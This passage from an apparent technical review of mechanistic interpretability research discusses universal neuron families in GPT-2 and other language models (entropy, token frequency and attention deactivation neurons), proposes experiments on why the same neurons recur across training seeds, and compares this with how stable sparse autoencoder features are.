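The neurons do not all respond to repetition in the same way. Neuron 11.2870 is strongly active only over the first few repeated tokens, when the repeat is least certain to continue. For instance, after "Mr. Smith", a second "Mr." may introduce someone else. Capping two of the other neurons slightly raised the entropy instead of lowering it.

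To test whether the induction heads drive these neurons, Stolfo and colleagues made a head attend only to the first token of the text, which largely switches it off. Restricting the strongest induction head this way reduced the average activation of neuron 11.2378 during the second copy from about 9 to about 4. Restricting the top three brought the activation close to its level in the first copy. They also replaced the strongest head's output with its average over the second copy, which removes information about the particular token it is copying. The activation fell only to about 8, so the neuron seems to respond mostly to a general signal that the text is repeating.

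The same average output had little effect when Stolfo and colleagues added it during the first copy, so the signal from the heads is apparently not enough by itself. For five of the six neurons, the induction heads also made no especially strong direct contribution. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that later layers relay the signal, possibly after combining it with one from heads that detect duplicate tokens.

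### Token frequency neurons

When a model can't predict the next token with confidence, a reasonable fallback is to give each token a probability that matches how often it occurs overall. Stolfo and colleagues found that Pythia 410M's less confident predictions tend to be closer to this frequency distribution. The entropy of a prediction had a correlation of −0.63 with its KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) from the token frequencies.

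They then looked for neurons that move predictions towards or away from the frequency distribution. If $f_i$ is the frequency of token $i$ in the training text, the relevant direction in logit space is

$$v_i = \log f_i - \overline{\log f}$$

where the second term is the average over the vocabulary. A neuron that adds $0.1\mathbf{v}$ to the logits favours common tokens. A token that makes up one in 20 of the text gains about 1.1 logits relative to one that makes up one in a million.

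Stolfo and colleagues ablated neurons in the last layer and measured the change in loss. They then measured it again after restoring the part of the logits that lies along $\mathbf{v}$:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{l}} = \mathbf{l}' + \frac{(\mathbf{l}-\mathbf{l}')\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{v}\|^2}\,\mathbf{v}$$

Here $\mathbf{l}$ and $\mathbf{l}'$ are the logits before and after ablation. If restoring this part removes much of the change in loss, the neuron works largely by shifting probability between common and rare tokens. Stolfo and colleagues call such neurons token frequency neurons and also found them in Pythia 1B and GPT-2 Small, where this direction accounted for about 60% of the effect of the strongest ones. In GPT-2 Small, however, the entropy neurons changed the distance from the frequency distribution much more than the token frequency neurons did.

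One of these neurons, 23.417 in Pythia 410M, lowers the logits of common tokens and raises those of rare ones, yet the model's output moves closer to the token frequency distribution when the neuron is more active. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model, on average, predicts common tokens more often than their frequency justifies, so lowering their logits brings the output closer to the true frequencies.

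The neuron's effect on confidence also depends on the text. It tends to lower the model's confidence on ordinary text, but when a passage repeated, capping the neuron raised the entropy, so it had been making the model more confident. This may be because the top predictions differ in the two cases. Lowering the scores of common tokens spreads out a prediction dominated by " the" but sharpens one dominated by a rare name.

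Gurnee and colleagues' taxonomy did not include token frequency neurons, probably because their tests were poorly suited to finding them. Their automated labels were yes/no properties, but frequency varies continuously. A token frequency neuron also affects most of the vocabulary, so someone looking only at the variance of its logit effect could mistake it for a partition neuron. Stolfo and colleagues found the family by asking what mechanism would be useful to a model, then testing for it.

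### Removing layer normalisation

If entropy neurons work by changing the normalisation divisor, they should stop working when the divisor is constant. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) provide a test in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They replaced the divisor in each layer normalisation of OpenAI's GPT-2 models with a fixed average, one normalisation at a time, and trained the model a little further after each change so that it could adapt. As a control, they gave another copy the same amount of further training with its normalisation intact.

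Baroni and colleagues found that the three strongest entropy neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium were the same in the original, the control and the version without normalisation. As the mechanism predicts, ablating any of them increased the loss in the original model but had no effect in the version without normalisation. However, ablation also had a much smaller effect in the control than in the original. Further training therefore weakened the neurons, which Baroni and colleagues attribute to their training settings, and removing normalisation explains only part of the difference between the original and the version without it.

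The model without normalisation was also more confident, with an average entropy of 2.53 compared with 2.86 for the original. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.034. Baroni and colleagues report 0.0019 for the original, but their confidence interval is 0.018 to 0.020, so the correct figure is probably 0.019. In that case the error slightly less than doubled, rather than increasing 18-fold.

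These figures compare the new model with the original rather than the control, so some of the overconfidence could come from the extra training. Baroni and colleagues also think the increase is too large to come only from the loss of entropy neurons. Other parts of the network now receive inputs that vary more in size, which may make their contributions less well calibrated.

The models nevertheless predict text almost as well without normalisation. GPT-2 Medium's loss on held-out web text was 2.764 without normalisation and 2.739 for the control. Entropy neurons are therefore not essential to a model of this kind, at least if it can adapt to losing them.

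The experiment also tested the assumption, used in calculating logit effects, that the normalisation divisor stays the same when a component's contribution changes. For attention heads in GPT-2 Small, estimates based on this assumption differed from the true direct effects by an average of 49% of the effects' typical size, while the error was zero without normalisation.

### Confidence after post-training

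Post-training, the further training that turns a base model that only continues text into an assistant, often changes how confident the model is. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) asked whether entropy neurons were responsible, comparing base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B. In each, they took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest weights and selected the ten whose effects on the logits varied least.

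The base and post-trained versions had many of the same entropy neurons, with very similar weight sizes and logit variances. Du and colleagues concluded that these neurons can't explain the difference in confidence. But their comparison used only the neurons' output weights, and post-training could change when an entropy neuron is active, or how strongly, without changing those weights much. This is a real concern because in the GPT-2 Medium control, the same three neurons stayed at the top of the list while the effect of ablating them fell sharply. To rule out entropy neurons, an analyst would have to ablate them in both versions and check whether the difference in confidence remains.

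The selection rule also returns ten neurons from any model, whether or not any of them control confidence, so finding ten in Llama 3.1 8B is not evidence that the family exists there.

Entropy neurons might also affect what an assistant answers, for example when a document in the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. A neuron that only rescales the logits can't change which answer is most likely, but it can change how often the model gives the less likely answer when sampling. If ablating an entropy neuron changed which of the two answers was more likely, the neuron would have to be doing more than rescaling.

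### Evidence across seeds and across families

Gurnee and colleagues identified entropy neurons by their weights rather than by matching activations, and they did not report whether L23.945 has a close match in the other medium models. Even if it does, its excess correlation could be low, because a broad signal such as general uncertainty raises the rotation baseline.

The evidence that the family recurs comes mostly from comparisons between different types of model.

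| Evidence | Models | What differs between them |
|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues changed entropy by fixing activations | Stanford's first small and first medium GPT-2 | Size |
| Stolfo and colleagues measured the effect through normalisation | OpenAI's GPT-2 Small and Medium, Pythia 410M and 1B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B, LLaMA2 7B | Design, size, training text and seed |
| Baroni and colleagues removed normalisation | Three versions of OpenAI's GPT-2 Medium | Further training of a single run |
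| Du and colleagues compared output weights | Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, before and after post-training | Further training of each base model |

None of these studies tested all five Stanford models of one size, so the closest thing to a comparison between seeds comes from combining their results. Gurnee and colleagues used Stanford's copies of GPT-2, while Stolfo and colleagues and Baroni and colleagues used OpenAI's originals. Together, they found entropy neurons in two training runs of GPT-2 small and two of GPT-2 medium. The Stanford and OpenAI runs also differ in their training text, so the results suggest that the family can still appear when both seed and text change, but two runs at each size are too few to show how reliably it does.

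The results for Llama and Mistral do not add to this evidence. A post-trained model starts from its base model's weights, so its neurons keep their indices and much of their function, whereas models trained from different seeds start from different weights.

Filling the gap would take little work. An analyst could find candidates in the other eight Stanford models using only their output weights and unembedding matrices, then ablate the candidates with and without a fixed divisor. Finding entropy neurons in every model would show only that the family recurs, since the number and strength of the neurons could still vary between seeds.

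### Attention deactivation neurons

Some neurons reduce the output of an attention head instead of rescaling the logits. An attention head takes a weighted average of vectors from the current token and earlier ones, with weights that add up to 1. In many heads, most of the weight often goes to the beginning-of-sequence token. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this effectively switches the head off, because the vector the head takes from that token is usually very short. For the median head in the first medium model, it was 19.4 times shorter than the average vector from other tokens.

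Suppose a head gives half of its attention to the first token and half to the others. If the first token's share rises to 90%, the others' share falls from 50% to 10%, so they contribute a fifth as much. The proportions among the other tokens stay the same. Because attention is computed with a softmax, raising the first token's attention score by about 2.2 is enough to cause this shift.

To find neurons that could cause such an increase, Gurnee and colleagues calculated

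$$h = \mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}^{\top}\mathbf{W}_Q^{\top}\mathbf{k}_{\text{BOS}}$$

for each pair of a neuron and an attention head, after scaling the neuron's output weights to length 1. The matrix $\mathbf{W}_Q$ turns the residual stream into the head's query, and $\mathbf{k}_{\text{BOS}}$ is the first token's key. The head pays more attention to a token when the query and that token's key point in similar directions. A positive $h$ therefore suggests that the neuron mutes the head, and a negative one that it makes the head more active.

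They tested this on neuron L4.3594, which had the highest score in its layer for one head in the next layer. They deleted the neuron's contribution from that head's input and changed nothing else. Where the neuron had been active, the head then paid less attention to the first token and its output grew, as predicted. They give five more examples from later layers, three of which involve the same head.

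These results show that attention deactivation neurons exist in one model, but not how common they are or how much they affect its predictions. Gurnee and colleagues measured changes in the size of the heads' outputs, not in the loss. They do not report repeating the test in the other four medium models, so the evidence that these neurons recur is weaker than it is for entropy neurons.

Attention to the first token does not depend on layer normalisation in the way that entropy neurons do. Baroni and colleagues counted the heads that give at least 30% of their attention to the first token. The share of such heads fell only from 55.3% to 45.3% after they removed normalisation, even though the first token's residual stream no longer had a much larger norm than those of other tokens. Neurons that mute heads could therefore still work in these models, and repeating the deletion experiment on the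 models would test this.

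## Why the same neurons form in separate training runs

The GPT-2 copies started from different random weights, so whatever makes a neuron recur must be something the runs had in common, such as their text, architecture or training settings. Comparing more seeds can't show which of these matters, because they are the same in every run. To find out, an experimenter has to change one of them and train several new models. The table lists the main candidates, what each could explain, and a change that would test it.

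| Shared by every run | What it could explain | Change to training | Expected result if it is a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nonlinearity that acts on each neuron separately | Why families consist of single neurons at all | Rotate the directions that the nonlinearity favours | Features line up with the rotated directions |
| Word frequencies and the tokeniser | Unigram, alphabet, partition and token frequency neurons | Split words differently, or change how often they occur | Neurons follow the new tokens and frequencies |
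| Weight decay | Neurons with one meaning, such as unigram and topic neurons | Train at several strengths, including zero | Fewer universal neurons without it |
| Layer normalisation | Entropy neurons | Train from the start without it | No entropy neurons |
| Attention weights that must add up to 1 | Attention deactivation neurons | Let a head give no attention to any token | No neurons that send attention to the first token |

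### Why features line up with single neurons

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, analysed a network with no nonlinearity, which turns an input $\mathbf{x}$ into hidden values $\mathbf{W}_1\mathbf{x}$ and then into an output $\mathbf{W}_2\mathbf{W}_1\mathbf{x}$. It learns the properties of items, for example that a canary can fly and an oak has bark. These associations in the training data break down into separate distinctions, such as animals versus plants, each with a strength $s$. If the network starts from small random weights, the time it takes to learn a distinction is roughly proportional to $1/s$. Separate runs on the same data therefore learn the stronger distinctions first, whatever their seed.

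Their hidden neurons can still be completely different. After training, the weights are

$$\mathbf{W}_1 = \mathbf{R}\sqrt{\mathbf{A}}\,\mathbf{V}^{\top} \qquad \mathbf{W}_2 = \mathbf{U}\sqrt{\mathbf{A}}\,\mathbf{R}^{\top}$$

The data determine $\mathbf{A}$, which holds the strengths, and $\mathbf{V}$ and $\mathbf{U}$, which describe how the items and properties fit each distinction. But $\mathbf{R}$ can be any rotation. It cancels out when the two matrices are multiplied, so it doesn't affect the predictions. Two runs from small starting weights will produce the same similarity between the hidden vectors for "canary" and "salmon", but a neuron in one run may have no counterpart in the other. With large starting weights, even the similarities can differ.

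Shared text is therefore not enough to produce universal neurons. Something must also distinguish the neurons from other directions in the layer, and the nonlinearity is the obvious candidate. Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, tested its effect in autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input. The networks differed only in their nonlinearity, which took one of two forms:

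$$f_{\text{ordinary}}(\mathbf{x})_i = \tanh(x_i) \qquad f_{\text{isotropic}}(\mathbf{x}) = \tanh(\|\mathbf{x}\|)\,\frac{\mathbf{x}}{\|\mathbf{x}\|}$$

*Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) defines an isotropic function as one that applies the same transformation in every direction. An ordinary activation function such as tanh squashes each entry of a vector separately, while the isotropic version squashes the vector's length and keeps its direction. For example, both functions shrink a vector of length 3 that points along one neuron's axis to a length of 0.995. If the vector points halfway between two axes, the isotropic function still shrinks it to 0.995, but the ordinary one shrinks it only to 1.37.

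The hidden vectors tended to cluster around particular directions with the ordinary function but stayed spread out with the isotropic one. Bird repeated the comparison with functions based on leaky ReLU and again found that their symmetry predicted the result. Preliminary results also linked the clustering to slightly worse reconstructions, so the clustering may come from the choice of nonlinearity and not from structure in the data. In a related experiment, *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) rotated the directions that the nonlinearity favours away from the neurons' axes, and the hidden vectors then aligned with the rotated directions.

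A good test in GPT-2 would apply the same rotation, replacing $\sigma(\mathbf{x})$ with $\mathbf{R}^{\top}\sigma(\mathbf{R}\mathbf{x})$, where $\mathbf{R}$ is a fixed random rotation. The layer's weights can absorb the rotation, so the layer could still compute exactly the same functions, and a loss of universal neurons could not result from a less capable architecture. If the nonlinearity is responsible for universal neurons, separate runs should match along the rotated directions. Matches along the original axes would need another explanation.

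An isotropic function would be a less clean replacement because it limits what the layer can compute. The model might then predict text less well, and its neurons might not match across seeds for that reason alone.

However, a nonlinearity favours every neuron's axis equally, so although it can explain why a feature ends up on a single neuron, it can't explain why separate runs learn the same features.

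### When every neuron must encode one variable

In *Complete or Sparse*, Junze Zhou and David Klindt prove that under certain conditions the data determine what every neuron encodes. They assume that the data come from $n$ latent variables, hidden quantities $z_1, \dots, z_n$ that are never negative and usually small. The network receives a scrambled version of these variables and learns to predict a label, which for a language model would be the next token. The vector $\mathbf{h}(\mathbf{z})$ holds its neurons' activations. The proof has four steps:

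1. The true log-odds of the labels are linear in the latent variables, and all $n$ variables matter. If the network has exactly $n$ neurons and reaches the lowest possible loss, its activations must be $\mathbf{h}(\mathbf{z}) = \mathbf{A}\mathbf{z}$ for some invertible matrix $\mathbf{A}$.
2. Neither the latent variables nor the activations can be negative, so $\mathbf{A}$ has no negative entries.
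3. Among these solutions, training selects the one with the lowest energy, which is the average squared length of the activation vector:

$$\mathbb{E}\|\mathbf{h}\|^2 = 2C + 2\sum_j\sum_{i<k} A_{ji}A_{jk}\,\mathbb{E}[r_i r_k]$$

4. Every term in the sum is zero or positive, so the energy is lowest when no neuron combines two variables. Because $\mathbf{A}$ is invertible, each variable then has exactly one neuron.

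Here $r_i$ is the average of latent variable $i$ for a given label. The constant $C$ is the average variance of the activations within a label, summed over the neurons. The theorem fixes $C$ because otherwise the network could reduce the energy by shrinking every activation.

Mixing variables raises a neuron's energy, measured as its average squared activation, even when its variance stays the same. For example, take two independent variables, $z_1$ and $z_2$, that each follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. A neuron that outputs $z_1$ has a variance of 1 and an average squared activation of 2. A neuron that outputs $(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ also has a variance of 1, but its mean is about 1.41 instead of 1, so its average squared activation is 3.

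The theorem's conclusion is that

$$\mathbf{h}(\mathbf{z}) = \mathbf{D}\mathbf{P}\mathbf{z}$$

where $\mathbf{P}$ reorders the variables and $\mathbf{D}$ multiplies each by a positive number. Two runs that met the conditions could differ only in the order and scale of their neurons. The search for a best match takes care of the order, and Pearson correlation ignores scale, so every neuron would have a perfect counterpart in every run.

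Zhou and Klindt tested the theorem in small networks with five latent variables and 100 labels, using ten seeds for each setting. With weight decay, the correlation between the latent variables and their matching neurons averaged 0.994 after a million updates. Without it, the average was 0.829, though a linear combination of the neurons recovered the variables almost perfectly. Only three of the ten seeds reached 0.9 without weight decay, while all ten reached it with the strongest weight decay, and much faster. Weight decay penalises weights rather than activations, but in these networks it seems to have the same effect as the theorem's energy penalty.

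This is direct evidence that weight decay can make separate runs converge on the same neurons, at least in a small network built to suit the theorem. An experimenter could test this in language models by training several seeds at each of several weight decay strengths and counting the universal neurons. They would have to compare models with similar losses, because weight decay also affects how well a model predicts.

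The results also depended heavily on the latent variables being positive. When Zhou and Klindt flipped the sign of each variable 10% of the time, the average correlation fell to 0.770, and at 50% it fell to 0.049. The example above suggests why. If variables are positive and negative equally often, their mixture averages zero, so mixing no longer raises the energy.

It is harder to explain why the correlation with weight decay was still 0.968 when the last hidden layer had no nonlinearity. Rotating such a layer and undoing the rotation in the classifier changes neither the predictions nor the sum of the squared weights, so weight decay by itself does not favour single neurons. The optimiser, Adam, may be responsible, because it sets a separate step size for every weight. Bird also lists optimisers among the parts of training that could favour particular axes.

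### Where language models depart from the theorem

The condition on the number of neurons is probably the most serious problem. The last layer of GPT-2 medium has 4,096 neurons, but they write to a residual stream with only 1,024 dimensions. Many different patterns of activation must therefore have the same direct effect on the logits, whereas in the theorem every pattern has a different effect. Nobody knows how many latent variables underlie ordinary text, but if superposition is common, they outnumber the neurons in a layer. Zhou and Klindt prove that when a network has too few neurons, the best activations are generally not even linear in the latent variables.

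The theorem also requires every label to be equally common, which next tokens are not. This may matter less, because unequal frequencies only add a constant to each label's logit, although Zhou and Klindt warn that extreme imbalance could affect training. The theorem also requires the latent variables to have the same entropy, or unpredictability, for every label. In simulations that strongly violated this condition, the average correlation fell to 0.662, but it recovered to 0.962 when the classifier could learn a separate offset for each label. Making the variables moderately dependent on each other had little effect, as did letting activations fall slightly below zero, as GELU does.

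The theorem also assumes that the label comes first and the latent variables depend on it, as when someone thinks of a digit and then writes it, whereas in a language model's training text, the earlier words come before the token to predict. That is closer to a second setting in *Complete or Sparse*, in which the latent variables determine the label. For that setting, the paper proves that the network preserves enough information for another algorithm to recover sparse latent variables, but not that single neurons encode them.

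The theorem shows that shared data and a preference for low energy can be enough to produce the same neurons in every run. It can't predict how many of GPT-2's neurons should recur. In the medium model, 1.27% did, far below the 100% that the theorem's conditions would imply.

### Interpretable neurons and their counterparts

The theory predicts that if two models have recovered some of the same latent variables, the neurons that encode a single variable most clearly will also have the closest counterparts in the other model. Researchers can test this in larger models.

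Zhou and Klindt gave each neuron an automated interpretability score, which is high for neurons with selective, consistent responses. They also measured each neuron's highest absolute correlation with any neuron in another model. In four image models, more interpretable neurons had closer counterparts in all 12 directed comparisons. Zhou and Klindt found the same relationship among the language models GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M and the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, but describe it as weaker.

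The input may be part of the reason. The language models received one word at a time, from the 100,000 most frequent words in Wikipedia, and only neurons in the last layer were recorded. A neuron that depends on the topic or the previous token would reveal little of what it does without context. Many neurons in late layers are also easier to understand by their effect on the next token than by the current word.

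The three language models differ in design and training text as well as in seed, so a weak relationship between them doesn't rule out a strong one between seeds of the same model. But both scores could be high because a neuron has a few very large activations, and there was no rotated or shuffled baseline to check this. Repeating the comparison on the five GPT-2 medium models, with ordinary text and neurons from every layer, would be a fairer test.

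### Word frequencies and the tokeniser

The training text is the most likely reason that separate runs form neurons for the same features. Dravid and colleagues proposed a mathematical model in which features compete for neurons according to their importance. A feature that appears in every paragraph can affect the loss far more often than one that appears once in a million tokens, so it is more likely to get its own neuron in every run.

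Some of these features depend on the tokeniser. If every space were a separate token, for example, the partition neuron that raises the logits of tokens beginning with a space would have no such set of tokens to act on. Alphabet neurons should change too, because a model whose tokens are single characters receives the "f" in "fish" directly and doesn't have to learn from context that the word begins with "f".

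To test the effect of word frequency, an experimenter could pick words that lack a universal neuron and add documents containing them to the training data until each word is ten times as common. If frequency matters, these words should gain unigram neurons in more seeds than similar words that stayed rare.

The predictions of separate runs show a related pattern. Fehlauer and colleagues compared five seeds of Pythia models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and measured the average KL divergence between the seeds' predictions on 4,662 tokens. They found four phases:

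| Training steps | Agreement between seeds | What the models are learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to about 16 | High, with almost no change | Very little; every token is still about equally likely |
| About 16 to 256 | Rises sharply | How often each token occurs, regardless of context |
| About 256 to 2,000 | Falls sharply | How to use context |
| After about 2,000 | Rises slowly in larger models | How to make better use of earlier text, probably through induction heads |

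The loss falls throughout, so in the third phase the runs become more accurate but less alike. The smallest models end training about as far apart as they began. For rare tokens, runs end further apart than they started, when all were close to guessing at random.

These results fit the idea that separate runs learn common things in the same way and rare things in different ways. But they concern the models' outputs, and two runs could make the same prediction with different neurons. The timing also suggests that convergence in predictions may be separate from convergence in neurons. A model can reproduce the overall frequency of tokens without recognising the current token, so unigram neurons are of little use at that stage. They may form mainly after step 256, while the runs' predictions are moving apart. The PolyPythia models have saved checkpoints from these early steps, so matching neurons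 across runs at steps 256 and 2,000 and at the end of training would test this.

### Layer normalisation and attention

Some families depend less on the training text than on a fixed part of the architecture. Entropy neurons need layer normalisation to work, but Baroni and colleagues removed it from a model that had already formed them, so their experiment can't show whether normalisation causes these neurons to form. Training several seeds without normalisation from the start would show whether any neurons in late layers still develop large weights and almost no effect on the logits. The models might limit their confidence another way, for example with stronger token frequency neurons.

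Attention deactivation neurons probably have a similar cause. Softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to 1, so a head can't attend to nothing and attends to the first token instead. Adding a constant to the softmax denominator would let the weights add up to less than 1. If these neurons exist only because the weights must add up to 1, they should be rare in models trained with this change.

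Voita and colleagues trained a model without position vectors. Only the oscillating position neurons failed to form, so the vectors seem to be necessary for that type but not for the rest of the family.

### When universal neurons appear

Nandan and colleagues followed the five small GPT-2 models through training. On average, 4.74% of neurons were universal after 100,000 steps, 5.56% after 200,000 and 5.71% after 300,000. The share at 100,000 steps was already more than four-fifths of the share at 300,000. Stricter and looser cut-offs gave the same pattern.

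Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The figure was above 90% in the last two of the 12 layers and lower in layers 2 to 5, counting from 0. Some of the apparent turnover may be trivial, because a neuron stops counting as universal if its excess correlation slips from 0.51 to 0.49. Some persistence is also unsurprising, since each run continues from its own weights. Most universal neurons seem to have formed before step 100,000, so these checkpoints come too late to show what caused them to form.

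The ablation results are more directly relevant to the cause. If neurons recur because they are necessary in every run, removing them should do more damage than removing others. Nandan and colleagues report that setting all the universal neurons to zero changed the models' predictions substantially, while setting all the non-universal neurons to zero changed them very little.

The second result, that removing the non-universal neurons has little effect, is hard to believe. A small GPT-2 model has 36,864 neurons, and about 94% of them are not universal. If nearly 35,000 neurons can be removed with so little effect, the remaining 2,100 must do almost all the useful computation in the feed-forward layers. Universal neurons are also active on fewer tokens than ordinary ones, so removing the ordinary neurons should disturb the model more often than removing the universal ones.

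Nandan and colleagues describe the control group as all non-universal neurons, both for the whole model and for single layers, and give no other size for it. A smaller control group would explain the result, because zeroing a random sample of about 2,100 ordinary neurons could easily do less damage than zeroing all the universal ones. The comparison remains doubtful until someone repeats it with a stated number of neurons in each group.

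Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons have large weights, which would confound the comparison even if the control group were the same size. Removing a neuron with larger output weights has a larger effect, whether or not the neuron recurs. A fair control would match each universal neuron with an ordinary neuron from the same layer that has a similar weight size and average activation.

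Nandan and colleagues also did not ablate any family separately and left this to future work. Their results can't show whether the damage came from unigram neurons, prediction neurons or some other group.

### The same method with different parts

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) chose a mathematical task for which they could list all the features a network could learn, which no one can yet do for language. Their networks learned to combine the elements of a group, such as the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Given two rearrangements $a$ and $b$, the network had to output the rearrangement $ab$ that has the same effect as carrying out both.

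A representation of a group assigns each element a matrix, $\rho(a)$, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined element. The simplest useful one here is the sign representation, which assigns +1 to a rearrangement made of an even number of swaps and −1 to one made of an odd number. The others use matrices with four to six rows. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that their networks solve the task in three steps:

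1. They look up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
2. The hidden neurons multiply them to get $\rho(ab)$.
3. The output layer scores each possible answer $c$ by the trace of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$, the sum of the diagonal entries, which is largest when $c = ab$.

The method works with several different representations, alone or together. The sign representation isn't enough on its own because it only narrows the 120 possible answers to 60.

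In one network with 128 hidden neurons, 7 handled only the sign representation, 119 handled only the four-dimensional standard representation, and 2 were always off. These groups resemble neuron families, but their definitions come from mathematics and existed before anyone looked at the network. The account is least complete for the multiplication step. The product $\rho(ab)$ makes up only 11.3% of the variance of the standard-representation neurons, although removing it ruins the predictions.

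Chughtai and colleagues then trained networks from 50 seeds on this group. The networks most often learned the sign and standard representations. Three others appeared less often, and the six-dimensional one never appeared. Most networks used two representations, but some used more. All the networks they examined, across seven groups and two architectures, used the same general method.

They call this weak universality, meaning that all networks draw from the same possible parts but each makes a somewhat arbitrary selection. Strong universality would require every network to learn the same parts. For neurons, weak universality means that the families come from a fixed list, but neither the families nor their members have to recur in every run.

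Which representations the networks learned was not completely random. They consistently learned the sign representation early in training, which suggests that simple features have an advantage. But a preference for small weights did not determine the outcome. The networks learned the standard representation more often than another four-dimensional one that performs better for the same total weight size.

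Language may allow fewer alternatives than the group task. One representation can replace another in the group task, but a neuron for "f" can't replace a neuron for "g" in a language model. Members of a family should therefore recur most reliably when each does something the others can't. Position neurons are more interchangeable, because a set of them could shift by a few tokens and still cover the whole text. But at least 20 position neurons in the first small GPT-2 model have close counterparts in other runs, so they don't vary freely.

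In the first medium model, eight letters have no alphabet neuron above the cut-off. If the other four models lack neurons for the same eight letters, something about those letters, such as how often they appear alone, probably determines which ones get a neuron. If each model lacks a different eight, the alphabet family is more like the representations in the group task, and the seed determines which of its possible members form.

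## Whether the families survive a change of units, classes or labels

The neuron families depend on three choices. Analysts took single neurons as their units, sorted them by the text that activates them or by their output weights, and gave each group a name in plain English. If the families are part of how language models compute, other reasonable choices should produce similar families. Researchers have tried alternatives to all three, though usually for reasons other than testing the families and in models other than GPT-2.

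### Sparse autoencoders have a seed of their own

The most common alternative to the neuron is a feature found by a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that an analyst trains on the activations of a finished model. It rewrites each activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ as

$$\mathbf{x} \approx z_1\mathbf{d}_1 + z_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + z_m\mathbf{d}_m$$

where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the fixed direction of feature $i$, $z_i$ is that feature's activation, and $m$ is the autoencoder's width. Nearly all the $z_i$ are zero on any one input. Some designs achieve this with a penalty on the total size of the activations, known as an L1 loss. The TopK design simply keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. If superposition has spread a feature over dozens of neurons, an autoencoder may be able to recover it as a single direction.

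A model's neurons are fixed once its training ends, but its autoencoder features also depend on a second training run with its own random starting weights. The neuron matching compared models trained from different seeds to test whether their computation recurs. Comparing their features instead adds variation between autoencoders, because each model needs its own. Training autoencoders from different seeds on the same model measures that variation separately. If two of these autoencoders share only 30% of their features, a comparison of two identical models would also find only about 30% of features shared.

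In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one feed-forward network in Llama 3 8B. When they changed only the autoencoder's seed, 30% of the features were shared. They also found that features depended on the seed in several layers of three language models. TopK autoencoders depended more on the seed than those with an L1 loss, even at the same level of sparsity. Paulo and Belrose concluded that the features are a useful way to break down activations, rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

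Narrower autoencoders agree much more across seeds. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained TopK autoencoders from different seeds on a Gemini embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector of 3,072 numbers. They paired features one to one, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between the two directions.

| Width | Features kept per input ($k$) | Matched across seeds | Share of width |
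|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

Two random directions in a space this large typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so accidental alignment can't explain the matches. Wider autoencoders have more matching features, but the matches make up a smaller share of the total. Dravid and colleagues found the same pattern for neurons in larger language models. The stability of autoencoder features therefore has to be reported for a given width, just as the share of universal neurons has to be reported for a given cut-off.

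### Which features recur

Peng and colleagues explain these results by supposing that a model's vectors are built from a fixed set of "atomic" features. Number these from the most common to the rarest, and let $p_i$ be the share of texts in which feature $i$ is active. They prove that, under certain conditions, a well-trained autoencoder of width $m$ recovers every feature for which

$$p_i \ge C\sum_{j>m} p_j$$

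where $C$ is a constant. A feature is safe if it is common compared with the combined frequency of all the features that don't fit. Suppose $p_i$ is proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ greater than 1. The sum then shrinks in proportion to $m^{1-\alpha}$, so the guarantee covers a number of features proportional to $m^{1-1/\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 2$, making the autoencoder eight times as wide raises the guaranteed number by a factor of only 2.8. The number of matches between widths of 4,096 and 32,768 actually rose by a factor of 5. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is weak, and their simulated autoencoders recovered far more than it promises.

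The theory also predicts that common features should persist as autoencoders get wider. At a width of 4,096, 72.6% of the Gemini features had a match in each of five wider autoencoders. In two embedding models, at widths of 16,384 and above, a randomly chosen feature that persisted was more common than a randomly chosen one that didn't about 80% to 92% of the time. This fits the theory, but it also has a simpler explanation. Common features affect the autoencoder's training loss more, so separate runs should learn the same ones even if there is no fixed set of atoms.

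Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied the features that fail to recur when the autoencoder is retrained with a new seed. Removing them does little harm, while the stable features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict text. Many of the unstable features respond to rare surface forms, such as an uncommon string of characters. They also tend to lie in subspaces that recur, though the individual directions within those subspaces change.

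A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose one autoencoder has three features along the axes of a three-dimensional space, and another has features along

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2,2,-1) \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1,2,2) \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2,-1,2)$$

These directions are also at right angles to one another and span the same space, but every cosine similarity between the two sets is either 0.67 or −0.33. At a cut-off of 0.7, none of the three features has a match, so counting matches would show complete disagreement even though comparing the subspaces would show complete agreement.

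If autoencoder features for rare surface forms are unstable, an analyst working with features might find the common words of the unigram neuron family in every run, but a different selection of its rare words each time.

### The alphabet family among autoencoder features

Letters allow a direct comparison between the two kinds of unit. Peng and colleagues gave the embedding models single English words. For each letter, they used half of the words to choose the autoencoder feature that best picked out words beginning with that letter, then tested the feature on the other half. Averaged over the letters and both models, the best features were most accurate in the two widest autoencoders.

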